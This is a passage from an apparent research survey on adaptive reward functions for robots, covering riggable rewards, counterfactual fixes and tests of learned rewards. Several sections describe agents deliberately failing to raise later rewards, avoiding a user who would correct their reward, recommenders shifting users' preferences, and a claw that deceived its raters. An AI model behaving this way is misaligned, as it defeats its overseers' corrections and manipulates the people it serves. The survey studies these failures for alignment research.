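An agent can still gain by influencing an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent normally earns 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the rewards so that it earns 1 if the other side wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the best policy is to swap and then lose.

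Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, usually on a larger set of possible environments, that gives the same observations and the same average reward function after every history. The two processes therefore have the same best policies.

This is only partly reassuring, because the matching process may use strange rewards. For the child whose parents answer independently, it could use 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward when both parents would say banker, and an equal mixture of the two when they would disagree. After the mother says banker, these cases are equally likely, and their rewards average to exactly the banker reward. A reward can also be wrong even if the learner can't influence it. The theorem covers the chess example too, so there is an uninfluenceable process under which swapping and losing is still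 the best policy.

### What the reward would have been

A counterfactual can make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward written on paper and sealed in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward written an hour ago can't influence it, but an agent told to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour can write its own. The third instruction, which is counterfactual, is to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on, so the agent gains nothing by writing one.

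In general, the designer picks a fixed default policy π₀ and uses

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) P(R | h).

This is the reward that the process would have produced if the learner had followed π₀, whatever it actually does.

They tested the idea in a small grid. Money lies one step north of the agent and a stethoscope one step south, while the father stands one step west and the mother two steps east. Taking the money is worth 10 under the banker reward, taking the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward, and each step subtracts 0.1. Until the agent asks a parent, its reward is an equal mixture of the two rewards. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer defines the correct reward. Both agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method for estimating the value of each action. Each setting had 1,000 training runs. The table gives the values of the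 policies the agents learned.

| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reward | Standard agent, by the correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother always said banker, the standard agent walked to her and back before taking the money, although her answer was never in doubt. When both parents would have said doctor, it avoided them and took the money, because half of the reward of 10 is more than the reward of 1 it could get after asking. When the parents' answers were independent, it asked the father because he was nearer, and so it often pursued the wrong career.

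These were very simple learners, so exploiting a riggable reward doesn't require sophisticated planning. But the reward changed during an episode, and the agent's return included the effect of the change, whereas most of the robot methods described earlier revise the reward between episodes or rounds of training.

### Which robot rewards can a robot shift?

A penalty that grows on a fixed timetable is uninfluenceable because the robot's actions can't change the timetable. The same is true of a frozen model that scores video. The method of He and Dragan, which treats the designer's weights as evidence about a fixed intended reward, comes close to being uninfluenceable if its assumptions about how designers choose weights are right.

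Most other adaptive rewards are riggable. In the two-stage method of Freitag and colleagues, a robot whose predicted return stays below the threshold is never penalized for large actions. A constraint multiplier falls after a period of gentle walking, which reduces the penalty for vigorous walking later. Such influence is not always harmful, since here the robot lowers the penalty by staying under the limit, as the designer wanted. Human supervision doesn't remove the problem, as Armstrong and colleagues expect that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

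The counterfactual remedy fits these methods badly. If a designer based every revision on the success rate of a frozen reference policy, the learning robot could not influence the revisions, but the reward would also stop responding to the robot's progress, which is the main reason for adapting it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that an agent with a counterfactual reward may ignore a real correction if nobody would have made it under the default policy.

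### Failing first in the flag grid

In the flag grid of Kwon and colleagues, the update rule raises the reward for the next stage when the success rate is low, so a robot could gain a lot by holding back at first. Suppose training has two equally long rounds with a possible update between them, and one episode is counted from each. A robot that finishes the task in both rounds triggers no update and earns 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68. A robot that collects one flag in the first round, triggering an update, and finishes the task in the second earns 0.39 + 13.85 = 14.24.

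These numbers don't isolate the effect of influence, because with γ = 0.9 the robot already earns more in the first round from collecting one flag than from finishing. Without discounting, finishing earns 2 and collecting one flag earns 1, so a robot that considers only the current episode finishes. Over both rounds, finishing every time earns 2 + 2 = 4, while failing first earns 1 + 102 = 103, so a robot that considers both rounds fails first.

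With more rounds, failing for longer pays even better. Each failed round adds 100 to the reward for the last flag, and the increase is permanent. If a robot fails in the first k of ten rounds and finishes in the rest, its total is

k + (10 − k)(2 + 100k).

This reaches its maximum of 2,515 at k = 5, compared with 20 for finishing every time. The robot would have to stop short of the second flag consistently, because if it occasionally succeeds, the update leaves the rewards for progress unchanged.

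### Why ordinary training would not find this plan

In ordinary episodic training, the learner credits an action only with the rewards that follow it in the same episode. When the reward for the last flag rises to 101, the learner therefore credits the actions that lead to that flag, not the failures in earlier episodes that caused the rise. Without discounting, a robot trained this way would learn to finish in the first round if it found the route, and the rule would never raise the reward.

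Everitt and colleagues make the reasoning more precise by comparing agents in a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds, but the initial reward mistakenly favours rocks. A user in the grid corrects the reward if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two squares that reverse the values of rocks and diamonds.

An agent that maximises all the reward it will ever receive, under whatever reward function applies at the time, makes both rocks and diamonds valuable and collects both. A second agent judges its plans by the current reward function but foresees that a revision would change its later actions, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A third agent also judges its plans by the current reward function but ignores the possibility of revision, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the user. In this grid, it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

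Episodic robot training most resembles the agent that ignores revisions, because it optimises each episode under the reward in force. Relabelling the replay buffer after each revision, as PEBBLE does, makes the resemblance closer because old experience is then scored with the current reward too. Everitt and colleagues also cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may ignore revisions by default, while some versions of SARSA may anticipate them. SARSA is similar to Q-learning but learns from the action the agent actually takes next.

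The robot's lack of incentive to influence how its reward is revised depends on two assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the robot's actions, and it must score states of the world rather than future versions of the reward function. The first assumption would fail if a technician watched the current reward weights on a screen and treated the robot differently as they changed.

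### When the incentive returns

If a robot works continuously, without episodes, its return can extend past a revision, and the discount factor determines how much the revision matters. Suppose a robot acts every 50 milliseconds and a revision one minute away would add 100 points. With γ = 0.99, those points are worth less than 0.001 now, so the robot has practically no reason to work towards them. With γ = 0.999, they are worth about 30.

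In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about AI systems that can permanently change a person's preferences. If such a system could then get more reward per step on average than it ever could without the change, every best policy makes the change once the horizon is long enough. In one of their examples, a recommender loses 100 points when it first shows a man conspiracy theories, but gains 100 at each later step because he has come to like them, so it has a net gain from the third step on.

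A short horizon doesn't always help. Clickbait gives a recommender more reward immediately but less later, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it and a more far-sighted one doesn't. Carroll and colleagues also warn that retraining the reward model may not undo an unwanted change in people's preferences, because their new feedback may reflect that change. Something similar could happen with robots trained on human comparisons, for instance if a supervisor gets used to an arm's jerky movements and stops marking them down.

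Memory across episodes could also matter, because a single policy can fail in early rounds and succeed in later ones only if it can tell the rounds apart. Kwon and colleagues' learner receives only the robot's situation and the stage of the task. A policy could tell the rounds apart if it had lasting memory, or if it received the current reward weights as an input, as in one version of BiPaRS. Memory would not be enough unless training also optimised the total over several rounds.

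### Selection by an outer loop

A learner that optimises only immediate reward can still acquire far-sighted behaviour if another program selects among learners. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with agents that could raise future rewards by changing their own situation. They call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would increase performance, *revealed* if the learner would adopt it given enough training and capacity, and *pursued* if the learner does adopt it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

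One test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating subtracts 0.5 points now and adds 1 point at the next step. The agents used a discount factor of zero, so they should always have defected. They almost always did when trained with a standard learning algorithm.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Many learners now cooperated, especially in large populations. Those that had been cooperating had earned more by the time they were compared, so population-based training copied them, even though each learner still ignored future rewards.

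Agents also cooperated for reasons other than looking further ahead. Some cooperated even when the outer loop compared them after every step, and in three of five runs ordinary Q-learning cooperated 80–90% of the time with no outer loop. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly sees cooperation followed by cooperation, worth 0, and defection followed by defection, worth −0.5, so it can learn to value cooperation from this correlation. A short-sighted objective therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

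Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves each learner between copies of the environment so that another learner benefits from its investment. This greatly reduced cooperation in the simple tests, though up to 20% remained with small populations and very short intervals. The method did not work well in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster.

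A robot designer could create a similar problem by training several robots in parallel, revising each one's reward separately and copying the robot with the highest training reward. In the undiscounted flag grid, a robot that failed in the first round and then learned to finish would score 102, while one that finished from the start would score 2. The designer would copy the robot that failed at first, along with its settings, and repeated copying might gradually favour settings that delay success. Comparing the robots by success rate would remove this advantage. The teacher network that sets reward weights in Reward Training Wheels also learns across many revisions, but its own reward is the student's task reward, so raising the auxiliary weights doesn't directly increase it.

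### Do potential-based bonuses avoid the problem?

If the potential of every final state is zero and the program revises the potential only between episodes, the discounted bonuses in episode k add up to −Φ_k(s₀), where Φ_k is the potential used in that episode and s₀ is the starting state. The robot can't change this total during the episode. But its behaviour in one episode may affect how the program revises the potential, and so may change the total in later episodes.

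Suppose an arm learns its potential from how often each position appears in good and bad episodes, as Chen and colleagues' arm did. If the starting position has a score of 0.5, each episode's bonuses total −0.5. The arm could lower that score to −0.5 by lingering at the start during its worst episodes. The bonuses in every later episode would then total +0.5, a gain of 1 regardless of what the arm did. Ordinary episodic training would not encourage this, but a learner that optimized total reward across many episodes might do it. The gain per episode can't exceed 2 because the scores lie between −1 and 1, whereas the gain from repeated updates to a stage bonus has no such limit.

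The designer can close this gap by subtracting the starting state's score from the potential of every state except the final ones. The starting state's potential is then always zero, and so is each episode's total. If the robot starts from different states at random, subtracting their average score has the same effect on average.

In a continuing task, Devlin and Kudenko's form of the bonus avoids the problem without this correction. As long as the potential stays bounded, the bonuses over the robot's whole life add up to −Φ₀(s₀), which the designer fixed before the robot first acted. Restarting episodes prevents a learner from planning around stage bonuses, but it also interrupts the sum that would otherwise make changes to the potential cancel.

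### What robots have actually done

The agents that exploited these incentives in experiments were small programs in grids, games and a simulated recommender. None of the robot studies described earlier reports a robot failing in order to get a better reward later, but those studies measured learning speed and success and did not test for this.

The closest case is the simulated claw that only appeared to grasp its object, which misled the people whose choices trained its reward model. If people preferred clips that looked like a grasp, ordinary training on the updated reward would have been enough to reinforce this behavior. The claw need not have given up reward in one round to gain more in the next.

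*DeliveryGym* (2026) keeps the reward fixed but gives a simulated delivery agent more practice at whatever it currently does badly, such as obeying traffic rules or finding a way around obstacles. After 100 updates, the agent's income was 18% higher than when tasks were chosen uniformly. An agent that planned across updates could still gain by doing badly at a skill whose practice tasks give high rewards. Comparing incomes can't show whether an agent does this.

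A direct test would be to train robots in pairs. One robot's failures would trigger revisions of its reward, and its partner would receive the same revisions at the same times, regardless of its own performance. Only the first robot could gain by failing. If the robots whose failures triggered revisions failed more often than their partners, and did so mainly when their training counted rewards beyond the next revision, that would be good evidence that they had learned to influence their rewards.

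## Do adaptive rewards work beyond the tasks on which they were tested?

Most studies of adaptive rewards train a robot on a task and then measure how well the same robot does the same task. A designer with a different robot or a different task needs to know more than that, and four kinds of test can help:

- **Retraining:** a new policy starts from scratch and learns from the final version of the reward.
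- **Changed conditions:** the task stays the same, but the robot meets objects, positions or ground that were absent from its training.
- **New tasks:** the designer applies the update rule to another task without changing its settings.
- **Transfer:** a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical robot.

A method can pass one of these tests and fail another. Only the policy runs on the vehicle, so the vehicle may drive well on real rocks even if its final reward couldn't train a second one. Someone who needs only that policy can discard the reward. But McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that such a method has learned a policy and not really a reward. They point out that a designer may later want to use the reward with a stronger learning algorithm or a different network.

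The table covers seven methods. A dash means that the study's main results include no such test.

| Method | Tasks | Training runs per condition | Physical trials | Retraining | Changed conditions | New tasks, same settings | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage bonuses, Kwon and colleagues | 4 simulated, 3 versions each | 10 | None | – | – | Settings not listed by task | – |
| Two-stage reward, Freitag and colleagues | 15 simulated control tasks, 1 mobile robot | 4 | None | Failed in several tasks | – | Mixed | – |
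| Shrinking tolerance, Xie and colleagues | Humanoid motions | 3 | 10 | – | – | Passed across motions | Passed |
| Teacher network, Wang and colleagues | 2 driving tasks | Not stated | 5 per method | – | – | Settings differed | Passed in one task |
| Reward model from comparisons, McKinney and colleagues | 1 simulated runner, 2 grids | 10 rewards, 5 new policies each (runner) | None | Mixed | – | Settings differed | – |
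| Reward repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | 4 simulated | 3 to 9 | None | Mostly passed | – | Settings differed | – |
| Evolving scorer, Wu, Wang and colleagues | 2 on a physical arm | 1 reported | 100 per policy | – | Passed | Same schedule in both | Trained on the arm |

### Training a new policy on the final reward

McKinney and colleagues tested retraining on HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. A program compared pairs of 50-step clips using the true reward, which rewards forward speed and penalizes effort. Every run used 2,000 comparisons in 50 batches, and the reward model learned from each batch before the runner trained further. Only the amount of training between batches varied, so the runner's total training ranged from one million to eight million steps.

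McKinney and colleagues then froze each final reward model and used it to train five new runners with the same learning algorithm. They did this for ten reward models at each training length and scored all the runners by the true reward. With longer training, the original runners did better and the new ones did worse.

The clips suggest a reason. In one of the eight-million-step runs, nearly all the clips showed good running, while in a one-million-step run they ranged from poor to good. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the runner takes 800,000 steps to learn to run, and the reward model receives 50 batches of 40 comparisons, spread evenly over training. If training lasts one million steps, a batch arrives every 20,000 steps, so 40 batches, or 1,600 comparisons, come from the period when the runner is still learning. If training lasts eight million steps, a batch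 arrives every 160,000 steps, so only five batches, or 200 comparisons, come from that period.

The original runner is hardly affected, because it has stopped stumbling by the time most of the comparisons arrive. A new runner starts by stumbling, so its early learning depends on the part of the reward trained on the fewest comparisons. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis. A good test would be to add comparisons of poor running to the eight-million-step data and then retrain.

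McKinney and colleagues found a clearer fault in a 20-by-20 grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap. Agents earned reward for staying in the inner room, so the original agents spent most of their time there and the comparisons contained little information about the outer room. Some reward models gave high values to squares in the outer room that should have had none. They computed a near-optimal policy for each learned reward directly, so poor exploration could not explain the failures. Some of the new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero.

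Averaging five reward models fixed this. Suppose the inner room is worth 10 per step and one model wrongly gives an outer square 30, while the other four give it 0. The square's average is 6, so the agent stays inside. With the averaged reward, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging hardly changed the original policies, so tests of those alone would not have shown the benefit. Averaging works only if the models make different mistakes, and McKinney and colleagues caution that it may not help in larger tasks.

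In a second, smaller grid, longer training did not harm the new policies. After 400,000 steps, the learned reward had moved further from the true one by a standard measure of the distance between reward functions, but the new policies still reached the goal. The measure therefore cannot replace retraining as a test of the learned reward.

### Retraining on a repaired reward

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the check by training new policies with their repaired rewards for traffic, insulin and pandemic control, using three random seeds. The new policies came close to the best achievable performance in all three tasks when they trained for as long as the policies used during the repair. With further training, performance stayed about the same in the traffic task, improved in the pandemic task and eventually fell in the insulin task.

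Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not give a cause for the fall, but McKinney and colleagues' explanation would fit. In each round of the insulin repair, a policy trained for about 1.5 million steps before its attempts went to the judge. A policy that trains for much longer can find treatments that no earlier policy tried, and the correction has no data on those. This would differ from the runner's problem, which arose when new policies behaved worse than most of the clips. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training any new policy for the same number of steps as during the repair. This is sensible, but it means the designer can't safely use the reward to train a policy for longer.

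The repaired rewards otherwise held up better than the runner's, for two plausible reasons. Every round of comparisons included attempts by the mediocre comparison policy, so the data never came only from good behaviour. The designer's original reward also remained underneath the correction and still gave some guidance where there were no comparisons. The test may also have been easier if the new policies started from the comparison policy, as those in the repair did, because they would have skipped the clumsy early stage that caused trouble for the runner.

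Rewards made of hand-written terms should suffer less from gaps in the data. A penalty on motor effort uses the same formula in every state, including those the robot has never visited, so only its weight can be wrong. New policies trained successfully with the weights that Hu and colleagues saved from their pole-balancing task. Systems such as Eureka make this test part of the search by training a new policy on each candidate reward.

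The two-stage reward of Freitag and colleagues fails this test for a different reason. Its final version is the designer's full reward, and in several tasks, robots trained on this reward from the start learned only to save effort. In such tasks, a designer who wants to train another robot has to keep the order of the stages as well as the final reward, though this is not a flaw in the method.

### When conditions change

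The most direct evidence on changed conditions comes from RLER, the method with the evolving scorer, whose final policies did better than its starting ones when objects moved or rotated. This result doesn't show whether the scorer itself still gives sensible scores in a new setting. A flawed reward can look correct for a long time before a change in conditions exposes the flaw.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) gives an example from simple grids. A reward model learned to predict the true reward from an expert's behaviour. In the grid that supplied the data, its output closely matched the true reward, and policies trained on either reward earned almost the same return. But the model had learned a different function, which would lead the agent in a new grid to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of zero. A model that rewards the goal's disappearance would make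 this mistake, because the goal can disappear either when the agent reaches it or when the object destroys it.

Kwon and colleagues trained the learner separately in each of their noisy and infeasible environments. Their results show how well the update rule handles noise during training, but not how a robot trained without noise would perform if it encountered noise later, or whether a reward revised in one environment would suit another.

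### Who tunes the tuner?

An adaptive method replaces some of the designer's choices with others. With Kwon and colleagues' rule, the designer must choose a bonus size, an interval between updates, a success threshold and, for the hybrid reward, a penalty size. Kwon and colleagues recommend penalties of about 0.001 or 0.0001 per step, at least a hundred times smaller than those in their flag grid, but acknowledge that the best settings can depend on the task.

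The teacher network of Wang and colleagues used the same learning rate in both driving tasks, but it updated every ten episodes in the corridors and every two on rough ground. The designer also fixes the size of each reward term before the teacher starts. Off-road, the tilt penalty is 0.5 and the teacher multiplies it by a weight between 0 and 1, so it could not raise the penalty to 2 if the vehicle needed that.

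Reward repair required more tuning. The penalties on the correction followed one formula in all four tasks, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tuned the correction network's settings separately for each. They considered two learning rates, three training lengths, two depths, two widths, and weight decay (a way to limit overfitting) on or off, for a total of 48 combinations, and ended up with a different one for each task. The search took fairly little compute, because testing a combination required fitting a network to stored comparisons but not training another policy.

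A more serious difficulty is that some of those comparisons involved attempts by a policy trained on the intended reward. A designer with a new task has no such policy, and with one would have no need to repair the reward. The search does not make the comparison with other methods unfair, since the methods that learned a reward from scratch used the same kind of search, and some also had further settings chosen by their intended return. But it remains unclear how well the repair would work on a new task if the settings were chosen using only the information a designer would have.

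The repair method handled different faults within the same tasks. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed the reward for speed from an otherwise correct traffic reward, the method corrected the fault after one round. In the tomato grid, they penalised visits to three of the nine tomatoes. The agent still came close to the best performance, but it needed more comparisons than with the original fault.

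The units of a setting affect how well it carries over to other tasks. Freitag and colleagues used one switching threshold, a predicted return of 50, across 15 control tasks, which is the broadest test of unchanged settings in the table. It worked in most tasks, although some runs never reached the threshold. But doubling every reward in a task would double the predicted return, and the robot would switch earlier without performing any better. The tolerance rule of Xie and colleagues avoids this by adjusting to the robot's own error, whether that is typically 0.01 or 10. A success threshold of 80% also means much the same in any task, though some tasks may be too hard for any policy to reach it.

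The best setting can also depend on whether the designer wants to keep the policy or the reward. In McKinney and colleagues' runner experiment, long training between batches of comparisons produced the best original policies but the worst rewards for retraining. A designer who chose the interval based on the original policy's performance would therefore have chosen the wrong one for a reward that others would reuse.

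### From simulation to a physical robot

Xie and colleagues' humanoid and Wang and colleagues' off-road vehicle both worked outside simulation, but only Wang and colleagues also ran a fixed-reward policy on the physical robot. Transfer is a useful check on gaming because a physical robot can't exploit bugs in the simulator's physics. It does not catch gaming that works equally well in the real world, such as pressing on a scale.

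Simulation poorly predicted how much the vehicle would tilt. On the physical rocks, it rolled about half as much with the teacher's policy as with the expert's. In simulation, it rolled about equally with both policies, but its average forward and backward tilt was 6.1 degrees with the teacher's policy and 5.3 with the expert's. The simulated figures may reflect that a vehicle which gets stuck early never reaches the steepest ground, so its average tilt stays low. With only five physical runs per policy, chance could also account for part of the difference.

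Continuing to revise the reward on a physical robot is harder than transferring a finished policy, because each revision has to be based on far fewer attempts than in simulation. Suppose a rule revises the reward whenever the measured success rate is below 80%, and the robot's true success rate is 85%. With ten attempts per check, the measured rate falls below 80% about 18% of the time, and the rule revises the reward unnecessarily. With 100 attempts, this happens about 7% of the time, but 100 attempts may take a physical robot all day.

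RLER shows that a reward can be revised on a physical arm with 50 attempts per round. Its scorer learns from every moment of each attempt, so it gets more information from those attempts than a rule that uses only the overall success rate.

### Counting all the training

A fair comparison should count each method's tuning as well as its final training run. In the corridors, Wang and colleagues' robot reached a given success rate with about 35% less training than a robot with the expert's weights. If the designer needs two runs to find good settings for the teacher, the total is 2 × 0.65 = 1.3 times the training of one run with the expert's weights. Off-road, they report training that was three times as fast, so three runs would take as long as one with the expert's weights. The expert's weights presumably took some trial and error too, which should also be counted.

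Trying many settings also makes the best-scoring one look better than it is. Suppose ten settings are equally good, and their measured success rates vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will score nearly 8 points above its true rate. This bias affects both fixed and adaptive rewards, but it favours whichever method the researchers tuned more. Testing the chosen setting again with new training runs removes the bias.

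Some existing comparisons, such as RLER against its fixed scorer and ORSO against other search methods, match some of the resources each method uses, but they don't count the work of choosing the methods' settings.

A simple fixed reward can do as well as an adaptive one. In Kwon and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, a reward of 1 for each stage did so, with no bonus size or update interval to choose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conjecture that editing a reward by hand is slower than their repair method and requires more expertise, but none of the methods they compared it with had a person edit the reward. Their method trains a new policy in every round, so the natural comparison is with a designer who sees the same number of trained policies and edits the reward after each one.

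Bahrpeyma compares twelve families of adaptive methods by the information they use and the guarantees they offer. This helps a designer narrow the choice, but choosing between two suitable methods would still require testing both on the same tasks with the same total budget.

### Scores that the update rule never sees

A method can pass all four tests and still produce the wrong behaviour if the tests use the same score that guided the revisions. Kwon and colleagues' update rule and main success measure both depend on how often episodes end in the automaton's accepting stage, so a faulty stage detector would distort both. Wang and colleagues' teacher earns its reward when the robot reaches the target, which is also what their success rate measures. Their roll and pitch figures are more independent, although one of the terms the teacher adjusts penalises tilting.

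Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues score the intended reward separately from the training reward, but the judge that guided the repair also used the intended reward, so its comparisons took into account everything that counted in the final score. They also tested a judge that made more random errors, but this doesn't show how well the repair would work with a judge that overlooks the same thing in every comparison, because random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

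The pandemic task would be a good test of this. An experimenter could leave the political cost of lockdowns out of the judge's reward as well as the designer's, keep it in the final score, and measure how much of the improvement remains.
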